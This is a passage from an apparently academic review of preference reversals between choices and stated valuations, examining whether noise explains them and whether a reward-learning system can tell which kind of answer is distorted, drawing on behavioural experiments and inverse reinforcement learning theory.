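Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. He bases it on whether a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality) instead of how the person reasons (procedural rationality). This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone does not determine how to resolve a reversal. The person in the opening example could become consistent either by lowering their price for the $-bet or by choosing it.

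### Regular answers and easier comparisons

Another reply is that people's answers are often regular within a task. Bernheim and Rangel cite research on "coherent arbitrariness", which found that an irrelevant number shifts people's valuations, but their choices satisfy the standard axioms while that number is fixed. This regularity lets a learner predict answers to further questions of the same kind. It does not refute the constructivist view, because a person who constructs every price by the same method will also give regular prices.

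A conflict between two closely matched bets also does not show that every comparison is unsettled, because experimenters choose pairs that are likely to produce reversals. Braga describes a 1994 experiment in which Harrison raised the expected value of the P-bets above that of the $-bets. Reversals of both kinds fell from 45% of choices to 15% when the difference was 50 cents, and to 10% when it was a dollar. The drop is unsurprising, since a dollar was between 26% and 79% of the $-bet's expected value, but it shows that large differences in value can outweigh the effect of how the question is asked.

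### What would count against construction

The constructivist view is hard to test because almost any conflict between answers fits it. The market experiments that eliminated reversals don't settle the question either. The participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have constructed a consistent preference because inconsistency cost them money.

A better test would randomly assign people to start with choices or with prices, then give everyone the same feedback until each person's choices and prices agreed. If the group that started with prices ended up favouring the $-bet more often, the first question would have helped to create the preference. If both groups ended up with the same mix of preferences, that would be only weak evidence against the constructivist view, because the feedback might have taught everyone the same rule, such as picking the bet with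 the higher expected value.

Stronger evidence would come from differences between individuals. Before the training, the researchers could ask participants to rate the bets, which requires neither a choice nor a price. If those ratings predicted which bet each person eventually settled on, equally well in both groups and after accounting for general attitudes to risk, it would be hard to argue that the later questions created the preference.

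## Can noise alone explain the disagreement?

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the noise explanation against 747 existing experiments. Noise alone could explain most comparisons of group results, but it usually could not explain data that linked each person's choices to that person's valuations.

### What group results can rule out

The first dataset has 323 experiments. Of these, 314 come from Lu's 2026 meta-analysis, *Magnitude Effects in Preference Reversals*, which has usable figures for 462 experiments from 54 studies. The 314 are the ones a research assistant could confirm against the original papers. The other nine experiments in this dataset compare single choices with price lists. The second dataset has 424 experiments from two papers by McGranaghan and colleagues (2024 and 2026), who were studying other puzzles about risk but collected both choices and price-list valuations from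 the same people.

The safer option was more popular in choices than in valuations in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. The table compares the traditional test of equal shares, which assumes identical noise, with tests based on the weaker assumptions described earlier. An experiment can fall outside the permitted region by chance, so the table also gives the percentage that sampling error cannot explain.

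| Assumptions, besides one true value per person | Earlier experiments: outside region | Earlier experiments: rejected | McGranaghan data: outside region | McGranaghan data: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise | Nearly all | 67% | Nearly all | 55% |
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 45% | 20% | 23% | 12% |

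Even under the strictest assumptions in the last row, 80 to 88% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. But this test is weak, because the permitted region covers half of all possible pairs of shares. A group fails only if one share is significantly above 50% and the other is significantly below it. A group of 100 people with shares of 57% for choices and 10% for valuations would pass, because a true share of 50% could easily produce 57% in a sample of that size. The first experiment of 1971, with 51% and 12%, would pass for the same reason.

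The test also treats each experiment separately, so it doesn't account for most of the gaps running in the same direction. Noisier choices could explain this shared direction too, if most people preferred the riskier option. In the McGranaghan data, the average valuation favoured the riskier option in about 70% of the observations, so noise could have produced much of the 80% figure.

### Linking each person's answers

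The McGranaghan data allow sharper tests because they contain each person's choice and valuation. The prediction that choices tend to follow the average valuation held up well. When the average valuation favoured the riskier option, 36% of people chose the safer one, and when it favoured the safer option, 65% did.

A second prediction of the noise explanation concerns people who were offered roughly the terms they had said would make them indifferent. Because of regression to the mean, more than half should choose the safer option when those terms favor it more than the average valuation does, and fewer than half when they favor it less. The actual figures were 63% and 55%, so only the first matches the prediction.

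To measure the size of the disagreement, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and both kinds of noise are normally distributed and independent of one another. The value a person acts on when choosing and the value they state then follow a joint normal distribution. In the simplest case, a choice between a gamble and a sure sum s, this gives a probit equation:

probability of choosing the sure sum = Φ(α + β₁(s − average stated value) + β₂(s − own stated value))

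The β₂ term reflects how good the offer is by the person's own valuation. The β₁ term corrects for regression to the mean. If someone states the average value and the offer equals it, both terms are zero and only α is left. If preferences are stable, this person takes the money half the time, so α should be zero. Dividing α by β₁ + β₂ converts it into dollars, because that sum measures how strongly choices respond to an extra dollar.

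Suppose that asking for a price adds $3 to every valuation in the earlier population, where true values average $12 with a standard deviation of $3, and the noise is $6 in choices and $2 in valuations. The average valuation is then $15, and someone who states $15 will take a sure $15 about 69% of the time. The regression would give α = 0.48 and β₁ + β₂ = 0.16, and 0.48/0.16 equals the $3 added to each valuation.

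The method needs several offers for the same gamble to separate α from β₁. The McGranaghan data contain 84 such groupings, each with four or six offers and an average of 815 people. Using the probit regression, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected equal mean preferences in 77% of the groupings. They rejected them in 82% using a maximum-likelihood version, which estimates the two means directly and treats each price-list answer as an interval.

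Neither choices nor valuations were consistently more cautious overall. Choices were more cautious in 54% of the groupings by the first method and 48% by the second, but the direction depended on the type of comparison. In the table, a positive gap means choices were more cautious. The gaps are in expected value, so a $10 difference in a prize that pays out 20% of the time counts as $2. Where there are two figures, the probit estimate comes first.

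| Comparison | Groupings | Average gap | Share choosing the safer option when α alone matters | Standard deviation of choices and of valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum and a gamble with two outcomes | 14 | $2.14, $2.03 | 63%, 62% | $18 and $12 |
| Sure sum and a gamble with three outcomes | 20 | −$1.63, −$3.27 | 42%, 37% | $51 and $15 |
| Two gambles with two outcomes each | 50 | $0.17, −$0.45 | 54%, 50% | $24 and $12 |

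The top row matches the usual finding that people are more cautious when they choose, but the middle row contradicts it, so a general preference for safer options when choosing cannot explain both.

Across all groupings, choices varied about twice as much as valuations. This variation includes differences between people, which are the same in both tasks if preferences are stable. The extra variation in choices must then be noise, so choice noise would be at least twice as large as valuation noise.

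### What else could fail

Preferences could be stable and one of the other assumptions wrong. Symmetry is the most doubtful of these. Across all 68,448 observations, the median valuation was $2.77 above the mean. The regression in effect compares the average valuation with the offer at which choices split evenly, and skewed answers can make the two differ even if preferences are stable. Skew of this size might account for some of the smaller gaps, but it is less likely to explain the gap for three-outcome gambles, which was $11 to $16 before the conversion to expected value.

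With a standard deviation of $51, however, choices barely responded to the amounts on offer, so those large gaps depend heavily on the normal curve assumed in estimating the point of indifference. The share choosing the safer option is a better measure of how much people's behaviour changed.

The large samples also partly explain the high rejection rates, since they can detect very small differences. But many of the differences were not small. In the case where stable preferences imply a share of 50%, the probit estimates, weighted by sample size, put the share below 40% in a quarter of the groupings and above 68% in another quarter.

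The test can also miss a real effect, because it compares averages and a response mode could raise some people's valuations while lowering other people's by the same amount.

### Answers in money and answers in probabilities

Collins and James asked whether noise and the unit in which people answer could together explain preference reversals. Sixty people each made 90 decisions, one of which determined their payment. The P-bets offered a 62 to 93% chance of $12, and the $-bets offered a 17 to 48% chance of $40.

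In the money version, people stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the probability version, they started with cash and named the smallest chance of a prize that they would accept in exchange. Someone might receive $8.40 and name a chance of winning $12, then receive $10 and name a chance of winning $40. By their own account, the first bet is worth $8.40 to them and the second $10, so they should prefer the second. The experimenters then raised the chance of winning the second bet by one or two percentage points, lowered the chance of winning the first by one or two points, and asked the person to choose between them.

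In a third version, people started with a bet and named the chance of winning $80 they would accept in exchange for it. Collins and James then fitted Blavatskyy's model, which assumes one expected-utility preference with noise, to each person's choices, money answers and answers in the cash-for-a-bet version.

| What people stated | Standard reversals, observed | Standard reversals, model | Non-standard reversals, observed | Non-standard reversals, model |
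|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price for a bet | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| Chance of a prize, in exchange for cash | 17.0% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Chance of $80, in exchange for a bet | 15.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

For selling prices, the model gets the total number of reversals roughly right: it predicts 41%, and the actual figure was 48%. What it misses is the direction. Noise should have produced the two kinds about equally often, but nearly all the reversals were standard. For probability answers, the model does much better. (In the middle row, each pair of bets could show only one kind of reversal, so the balance between the two kinds means little there.)

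Collins and James conclude that response mode and noise are both needed to explain the disagreement. The unit of the answer may not account for the whole improvement in their experiment, because people in the probability version also gave up cash instead of selling a bet, and their later choices were built from their own answers. Despite the improvement, people contradicted themselves more often within the probability task, for example by treating a lower chance of a prize as worth more than a higher chance of the same prize.

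Noise alone has a harder time explaining Collins and James's estimates for individuals. They also fitted the model separately to choices, selling prices and probability answers. People who were noisy in one task tended to be noisy in the others, with rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.64. Their attitudes to risk showed no such consistency, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03. If each person had one preference, people who were more risk-averse in one task should also have been more risk-averse in the others. With only 60 people and imprecise estimates, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but it should have detected a strong one.

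### Asking the same person again

Loomes and Pogrebna repeated every question so they could compare the middle of each person's answers across tasks. This comparison doesn't assume that the noise is normally distributed.

In their first experiment, 101 people chose eight times between a 30% chance of £40 (the $-bet) and a 70% chance of £15 (the P-bet). They also chose four times between each bet and each of nine sure sums, from £4 to £12. The researchers estimated a bet's value to a person by starting at £3.50 and adding 25p each time the person chose the bet over a sure sum, so 16 such choices out of 36 gave a value of £7.50.

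Reversals almost disappeared when people's values were inferred from their choices instead of stated. Only ten people mostly chose one bet even though their choices elsewhere implied that they valued the alternative more. Nine of the ten reversed in the standard direction, by no more than £1.50.

The second experiment had 184 participants and used slightly more extreme bets: a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also stated the value of each bet four times by moving a slider, and were paid under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The instructions did not mention buying, selling or prices, and the slider always started at zero.

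Values inferred from choices again produced few reversals, 12 standard and one non-standard. Medians of the stated values produced 117 standard reversals and one non-standard. The average stated value of the $-bet was £18.32, while the average inferred from choices was £6.55. For the P-bet, the averages were £8.87 and £8.18. Noise is far too small to explain the gap for the $-bet, since a typical person's four answers had a standard deviation of £2.89.

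Eighty-five people gave the $-bet a median value above £12, the most that the P-bet could pay, but chose the P-bet all eight times. If the $-bet really was worth more than £12 to them, choice noise with a median of zero would lead each of them to pick it at least half the time, so the chance of any one person choosing the P-bet eight times in a row would be at most 1 in 256. Errors in the medians could have put a few people in this group, but not all 85, who were nearly half the sample.

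The upward skew in Blavatskyy's model does not help much to explain the disagreement here either, because the researchers used medians. They add that their bets lie outside the range in which his assumptions allow such extreme reversals.

People were also consistent within each kind of task. The stated values of two similar $-bets had a rank correlation of 0.92, and those of two similar P-bets 0.85. But the correlation between a person's stated value for a bet and the value implied by their choices was only 0.17 for the $-bet and 0.31 for the P-bet. Noise alone would not weaken the correlations this much. Even if half of the variation in the choice-based values were noise, one underlying preference should give a correlation of nearly 0.7 for the $-bet.

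The low correlations also rule out a constant offset. If the slider had added the same £12 to everybody's value for the $-bet, the people who valued it most in their choices would still have stated the highest values. Instead, the difference between a person's stated values for the $-bet and the P-bet had a correlation of only 0.005 with the difference between their choice-based values. Loomes and Pogrebna infer that valuing and choosing involve different mental processes, though they do not model the valuation process.

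### The same test with delayed payments

*Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) applied this method to a choice from the 1990 study, between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. The payments were hypothetical. Participants chose between the two payments four times and stated four times what each was worth today. They also chose four times between each payment and each of 11 immediate sums from £400 to £1,400. The main analysis covers 102 people.

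Stated values again produced lopsided reversals, 47 standard and one non-standard. A standard reversal here means mostly choosing the earlier payment but valuing the later one more. Unlike in the experiments with bets, inferring values from choices barely helped, leaving 38 standard reversals and two non-standard ones.

These people's choices were circular. When they compared the two payments directly, 70 of the 102 picked the earlier one at least three times out of four. When they compared each payment with cash today, 62 of the 102 treated the later one as more valuable. Impatience alone cannot cause this, however extreme it is or however it changes with the length of the delay, because a person who gives each payment one present value will choose the payment with the higher value.

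Noise might explain part of the disagreement. The counting method pulls values towards £900, the middle of the range of sums, and more strongly when choices are noisier. Someone who valued the later payment at £750, with a standard deviation of £500 in their choices, would appear to value it at about £790. Choices about the later payment varied more, so this pull could have created some false reversals. Li and Loomes partly checked for this by treating differences of £25 or less as ties, which left 29 standard reversals and one non-standard one.

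People also stated values for both payments that were higher than their choices implied, by an average of £366 for the earlier one and £608 for the later one. The 1990 diagnosis attributed the reversals mainly to overpricing of the later payment and found little intransitivity. Li and Loomes argue that its method could hardly have found anything else. The method covered only cases where the preset sum fell between the two stated values, which left out almost two-thirds of the reversals in the delayed-payment study, and it had no category for an overpriced earlier payment.

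In their example, a person mostly chooses the earlier payment over the later one, but states a value of £1,150 for the earlier and £1,250 for the later. The person's choices between each payment and cash imply lower values of £875 and £925. If the preset sum lies between the stated values, at £1,200 for instance, the person would choose it over either payment, and under the 1990 method it would look as if only the later payment was overpriced. A sum of £900 would have revealed the circle, in which the person prefers the earlier payment to the later one, the later one to £900, and £900 to the earlier one.

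### Why the studies differ

Part of the answer may depend on how people gave their valuations. Li and Loomes also used price lists, which gave average values of £885 for the earlier payment and £911 for the later one, nearly the same as the £879 and £892 from single choices. The two methods differed mainly at the extremes. People took £1,400 today over the earlier payment in 93% of list answers and 85% of single choices, and they took £400 today over it in 10% of list answers and 23% of single choices.

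Single choices were therefore closer to 50% at both ends, with almost no difference near £900. One preference with noisier choices would produce this pattern, but Li and Loomes attribute it to the way people spread their answers over a list. Their data fit either explanation.

The valuations in the McGranaghan data also came from price lists, whereas Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state a number. If valuations from lists are generally closer to choices, that would help explain why O'Donoghue and colleagues found no overall tendency in either direction while Loomes and Pogrebna found a very strong one. But Shubatt and Yang's participants also used price lists, and they still tended to value the $-bet more highly.

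Of the two studies with repeated questions, one found that intransitive choices were rare for bets (7 to 10% of people), and the other found that they were common for delayed payments (about 37%). The bets were for real money, while the delayed payments were hypothetical. Cash today may also be a special alternative because it involves no wait, while both payments in the direct choice do. Each study used only one or two pairs of options, so neither shows how common intransitivity is in general.

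Despite these differences, the evidence is clear enough to reject noise as the only cause. Noise is large and differs between tasks. It can produce many reversals and even make those in group data lean misleadingly in one direction. But it does not explain why people put such high monetary values on unlikely large prizes, or why they do so again each time they are asked.

### A design that could decide the matter

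A better experiment would give the same people the same bets in every response mode and compare the middle of each person's answers across modes. Loomes and Pogrebna considered a thorough version, with closely spaced sums and ten repetitions of every choice, but estimated that a single pair of bets could require 400 or 500 choices.

A less demanding version would use people's own valuations to set the offers. Each participant would value a P-bet and a $-bet about ten times over several days, then choose a few times between each bet and a sure sum equal to their own median valuation of it. Some medians would be too high by chance and others too low, but these errors would roughly cancel across the group. If symmetric noise were the only problem, participants would choose the sure sum about half the time for both bets. With 200 people and five choices each, sampling error would be a few percentage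 points.

Participants would do this once with freely stated sums, once with price lists and once with probability equivalents, in random order. If they chose the sure sum far more than half the time only after stating a sum, and mainly for the $-bet, the cause would be having to state an amount of money. If price lists gave the same result, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of comparing the $-bet with money. Repeated choices between the two bets, and between each bet and a few sums on either side of its median, would show separately whether people's usual choices form a cycle.

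## Can a learner tell which answer is distorted?

Choices and valuations cannot show by themselves which of them is distorted, however many the learner collects.

### Two equations and three unknowns

Suppose that a person does have a settled preference, and let v be how much more they value the $-bet than the P-bet. Choosing adds an offset a to this lead, and valuing adds an offset b. With unlimited data the noise averages out, and the learner knows two numbers, c and m:

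- Choices reveal c = v + a.
- Valuations reveal m = v + b.
- Subtracting the first from the second gives m − c = b − a.

The learner can work out the difference between the offsets, but not v itself. Raising v by £1, or any other amount, and lowering both offsets by the same amount would produce the same data.

In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, choices implied that the $-bet was worth £1.63 less than the P-bet on average, while stated values put it £9.45 ahead. The offsets therefore differ by £11.08, but the data don't show how much of that difference comes from each. The P-bet is better by £1.63 if choices are accurate, while the $-bet is better by £9.45 if stated values are accurate and by £3.91 if the two offsets are equal and opposite.

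Asking in a third way, such as for a probability equivalent, doesn't show which answer is distorted, because it adds one equation but also one more unknown offset. Knowing the form of the distortion isn't enough either. In the earlier weighted-sum example, a learner could discover that the weight on the chance of winning is 0.2 higher in choices than in prices, but the person's true weight could be either of these or halfway between them.

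An offset may cancel when the learner compares two similar $-bets, but not when it compares a $-bet with a P-bet, which is where the answers conflict.

### Three agents who act alike

The two-offset problem is a mild case of a more general one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that produces the same behaviour.

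Three extreme agents illustrate this. All of them choose the P-bet and then put a higher price on the $-bet.

| Agent | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
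| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Do what the person does, whatever the rewards are |

The rational agent makes no mistakes, because it gets its reward from picking the P-bet when choosing and naming $5 for the $-bet when pricing. The anti-rational agent gets everything wrong. The two behave identically in every situation, so no further observation can tell them apart.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any such pair must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that description into any of the three agents, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

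A sensible account of the person is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one cited experiment, for example, the effect of an irrelevant number on what people would pay seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. The claim about length is a conjecture, but there is a proof that reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish even a sensible reward function from its opposite.

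The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest. The proofs exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code. The two-offset model already excludes anti-rational agents, and it still leaves v undetermined. The more practical objection, that nobody would let a learner consider such agents, is therefore fair only for the extreme cases.

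Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation cannot supply. They don't consider this hopeless, because people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. For preference reversals, an assumption as simple as "choices have no offset" would determine v, but justifying it is difficult.

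### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

One could give the learner a standard model and hope that the errors stay small. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. The model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit choice model to sequences of actions, so that people are more likely to take actions with higher long-run value.

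A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best courses of action if the person takes the best action most often in every situation and occasionally takes each of the others. If the best action is not the most frequent one, this is no longer guaranteed. The learner can recover the full ranking of courses of action only if the person is actually Boltzmann-rational, although it can be wrong about how noisy their choices are.

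A preference reversal violates the weaker condition in one of the two tasks. Suppose a person usually chooses the P-bet but usually prices the $-bet higher. Whichever bet is better, the person will usually favour the worse one in one of the tasks, and a logit learner trained on that task will get the order wrong. The tolerance for wrong noise levels helps if unequal noise is the only problem, but it doesn't protect against an offset.

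Contrary to what the same researchers expected in 2022, a learner with nearly the right discount rate is not guaranteed to infer nearly the right preferences, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank every course of action identically. For the standard models, even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a distance of 0.5, at which the two functions have almost nothing in common. This matters for delayed payments because people's choices and prices imply different discount rates, so a single assumed rate must be wrong for at least one of the tasks.

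They also proved that tiny changes in behaviour can correspond to nearly the maximum distance between reward functions. Under the logit formula, people choose the P-bet 51% of the time if it leads by 0.04 and 49% of the time if the $-bet leads by 0.04, so a shift of two percentage points reverses the inferred preference. If the bets are that close in value, the mistake does the person little harm. An offset makes it more serious, because an even split in choices can then hide a large difference in value.

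These theorems describe the worst case. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) similarly proves that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

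They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c₀) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c₀ measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The result requires, roughly, that no action becomes less popular and then more popular again as one reward parameter steadily rises. In tests with simulated biases and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the rewards.

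Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the preferences. Two very small reward functions can also be close together but represent opposite preferences. They also note that the bound assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

Even if the bound holds, we can learn little from it about preference reversals, because the errors there are large. No single logit model comes close to fitting both the choices and the prices in the first experiment of 1971.

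Knowing roughly what kind of mistake people make may help more than refining a standard model. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), learners that wrongly assumed noisy rationality inferred rewards very badly. Learners that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength often did much better. A learner might therefore benefit from knowing that people give extra weight to money when they state prices, even if it didn't know how much. But it would then already know which task is distorted.

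### Learning the distortion from known values

A learner could be trained on people whose preferences are already known, instead of assuming a model of the person. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict reward functions directly from behaviour, using examples for which the true reward function is known. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, this method makes the best possible use of the behaviour, however irrational. On simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards from poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

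The method works only if the learner is trained on the same kind of behaviour it is later applied to. This is a serious problem for gambles. An experimenter can give people vouchers, promise to redeem each for a fixed sum, and measure how far their answers differ from that sum. But a voucher for a guaranteed £5 involves no odds, so people may price it accurately and still overprice a small chance of £50. The distortion is likely to be largest for gambles, yet the experimenter has no true value to use as a label for them, because the value of a gamble depends on the person's attitude to risk.

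### Treating choices as the gold standard

The simplest anchor is to assume that a = 0, so that choices reveal v. One argument for this is that a person who makes a single paid choice receives the option they pick. In a price list, only one randomly drawn row counts for payment, so the person is in effect choosing one large gamble made up of all the rows. A person who violates the independence axiom may then answer a row differently from the same question on its own. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in 2019 that online workers took a gamble over a sure sum more often when the question was one row of a price list than when it stood alone, possibly for this reason.

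The argument shows that people have no reason to misreport their preference in a single choice, but not that the choice is undistorted. The prominence effect, for example, appeared with highway safety programmes, where neither the choices nor the matching answers earned anyone money. People may give the most important attribute too much weight when they choose, even when trying to pick what is best for them.

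A second, practical argument is that a learner making choices on someone's behalf may only need to predict what that person would choose. This avoids having to find v, but it also reproduces any mistakes people make when choosing. It also leaves open which choices to predict. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) cites several experiments in which people became more cautious over a long series of choices between gambles, so the learner would need to decide whether to use their early or late choices as the standard.

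### Response times

People usually decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when two options are close in value. A common explanation is that they accumulate evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. When the options are nearly equal, the evidence favors one and then the other, so the decision takes longer. A slow choice therefore suggests that the person values the options about equally.

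In 2021, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer used response times to infer preferences without assuming that noise is symmetric. Suppose someone faces the same two bets 100 times and picks the P-bet 60 times. If the noise is asymmetric, this does not prove that they prefer the P-bet, because many weak impressions in its favour could outnumber a few strong ones in favour of the $-bet. Faster choices indicate stronger impressions. If the person made 30 of the $-bet choices but only 10 of the P-bet choices within three seconds, most of the strong impressions favoured the $-bet, so the overall preference is unclear.

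If the P-bet is ahead at every time limit, the preference is clear. To see why, let L be the lead that the $-bet appears to have on one occasion, which is negative when the P-bet seems better. Its average is

average of L = ∫₀^∞ [P(L > k) − P(L < −k)] dk

If larger apparent leads produce faster decisions, each time limit corresponds to some value of k. P(L > k) is then how often the person picks the $-bet within that limit, and P(L < −k) is how often they pick the P-bet. If they pick the P-bet at least as often as the $-bet within every time limit, the expression in brackets is never positive, so the average lead cannot favour the $-bet.

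This solves a problem with noise but does not remove an offset. The average of L is c, the lead that people act on when choosing, and c still equals v + a. If choosing makes the P-bet look better than it is, people will also choose it faster.

The earlier evidence from response times has the same limitation. The model that Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues tested in 2016 assumes that choices follow true values and that prices overstate the value of the $-bet by an amount K. Suppose instead that prices are right on average, and that people undervalue the $-bet by K when they choose. If decision times depend on the values people act on, both versions predict the same choices, prices and decision times. The 2016 results are therefore good evidence that pricing and choosing differ systematically, but they cannot show which one is distorted.

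Using response times to anchor v therefore requires assuming that speed reflects the person's true values, not just the values they act on in that task. People also take longer when options are hard to compare, and an earlier pricing task can slow them down, as it did in the 2016 study.

### What people change when the conflict costs them money

If people revise one of their answers after seeing that they conflict, perhaps the answer they abandon was the distorted one. In an experiment that Chu and Chu published in 1990, participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. They soon stopped giving inconsistent answers, and the change carried over to new bets.

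In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson also carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered the values they put on the $-bet. Cherry and Shogren later found similar effects when people only heard about the costly trades. Loomes and colleagues report that people who had learned about the trades also tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes in other settings.

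This is the best evidence from revision that people come to see their high prices as mistakes. But the trades penalise only inconsistency. The person in the opening example could avoid them by pricing the $-bet below $3, pricing the P-bet above $5, or choosing the $-bet. They may lower the price of the $-bet because paying $5 for it is the most visible step in the cycle. They may also learn a general rule, such as "never name a high price for a long shot", which would explain the lower values elsewhere even if those values were no more accurate.

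An experiment could test this by presenting the same loss in two ways. One group would see it as paying too much for the $-bet, and the other as swapping a bet they had priced at $5 for one they had priced at $3. If the second group changed their choices but kept their prices, the revisions would depend on the presentation, and neither group's final answers could serve as an anchor.

### Repeated markets

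Markets provide feedback without directly penalising inconsistency. Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that reversals became less lopsided, and somewhat less common, when people repeatedly sold bets in second-price auctions. In these auctions, the person who asks for the least sells the bet at the second-lowest asking price.

Loomes and colleagues point out that this result has another possible explanation. The market price in these auctions is near the bottom of the range of asking prices. If people unsure of a bet's value adjust their own price towards the market price, asking prices will fall, probably furthest for the $-bet, because its large prize leaves the most room for high prices. Reversals would then become less common even if nobody had learned anything about their preferences. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

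To avoid this bias, Loomes and colleagues used auctions in which the middle bid or asking price set the market price. The 175 students they recruited traded in groups of five or seven. The $-bet gave a 19% chance of £18, and the P-bet gave an 81% chance of £4. The students bought and sold each bet in six consecutive rounds, then chose between the two at the end of the session. The table shows the number of people whose final choice conflicted with their prices.

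| Prices used | Standard reversals, first round | Standard reversals, sixth round | Non-standard reversals, first round | Non-standard reversals, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals did not fall for either kind of price. Experience did reduce a different inconsistency, the gap between what people asked for a bet and what they would pay for it. For the $-bet, the average gap shrank from £1.46 to £0.53.

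A market can correct a price only if the price leads to a bad trade. Someone who asks £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to them misses a profitable sale if the market price is £4, but loses nothing if it is £2.50.

People can learn from a missed sale only if they can tell that the bet is worth £3 to them. Participants learned the market price and whether they had traded, but did not see the bets played out between rounds. Someone who based their price on the size of the prize could do so in every round without noticing a mistake. The persistence of reversals therefore does not show that the prices were right.

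Loomes and colleagues argue that the high prices for the $-bet were the real anomaly. Its expected value was £3.42, but people still asked for an average of £4.14 in the sixth round. People who avoid risk, as most do when choosing between gambles, should not value a gamble above its expected value. This argument again judges prices by choices, and it fits this group less well than most, because about 57% of the students chose the $-bet even though it was much riskier and its expected value was only 18p higher than the P-bet's.

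Letting people reconsider their answers doesn't resolve the conflict. In 2010, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund found the fourfold pattern of risk-taking when people priced gambles, but not when they chose between each gamble and its expected value. The difference remained after participants had a chance to review and change their answers.

Arguments can change people's answers more effectively than time to reconsider, but the result may then depend on who does the arguing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a well-known choice problem, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. Treating revised answers as an anchor assumes that reflection moves people towards what they already preferred. A fair test of this would give people equally good arguments for both answers and check whether they still moved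 in the same direction.

### Acting without knowing which answer is right

A learner may have to act before anyone knows which answer is distorted. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that the learner consider every reward function that fits the feedback and take the action whose worst possible loss across them is smallest. They also use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

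Their method assumes that each piece of feedback is true of the person's reward function. In a reversal, if the choice means that the P-bet is at least as good and the prices mean that the $-bet is at least as good, the only reward functions left are those that rate the two bets equally. The learner would become certain that the person is indifferent, which neither answer suggests. If it also treated the strength of each preference as exact, no reward function would fit. The learner therefore has to allow for offsets first and decide how large they could be.

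Suppose the learner assumes that the truth in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment lies somewhere between the choices and the stated values. The $-bet is then worth between £1.63 less and £9.45 more than the P-bet. Giving someone the $-bet could cost them at most £1.63, while giving them the P-bet could cost them up to £9.45. If the learner has to pick one outright, it should therefore pick the $-bet, even for someone who always chooses the P-bet.

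The same feedback can be informative enough to pick a bet but not to estimate the difference in value. The safest estimate of that difference is the midpoint, £3.91 in favour of the $-bet, and it could be wrong by as much as £5.54.

The recommendation depends heavily on the assumed range. If choices might also overstate the value of the $-bet by up to £10, the $-bet could be worth as much as £11.63 less than the P-bet, and the P-bet becomes the safer option. When the worst possible loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if possible. More choices and prices of the same kind would make the estimates of c and m more precise, but would not show how far either is from v.

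## Combining choices and stated values in one reward model

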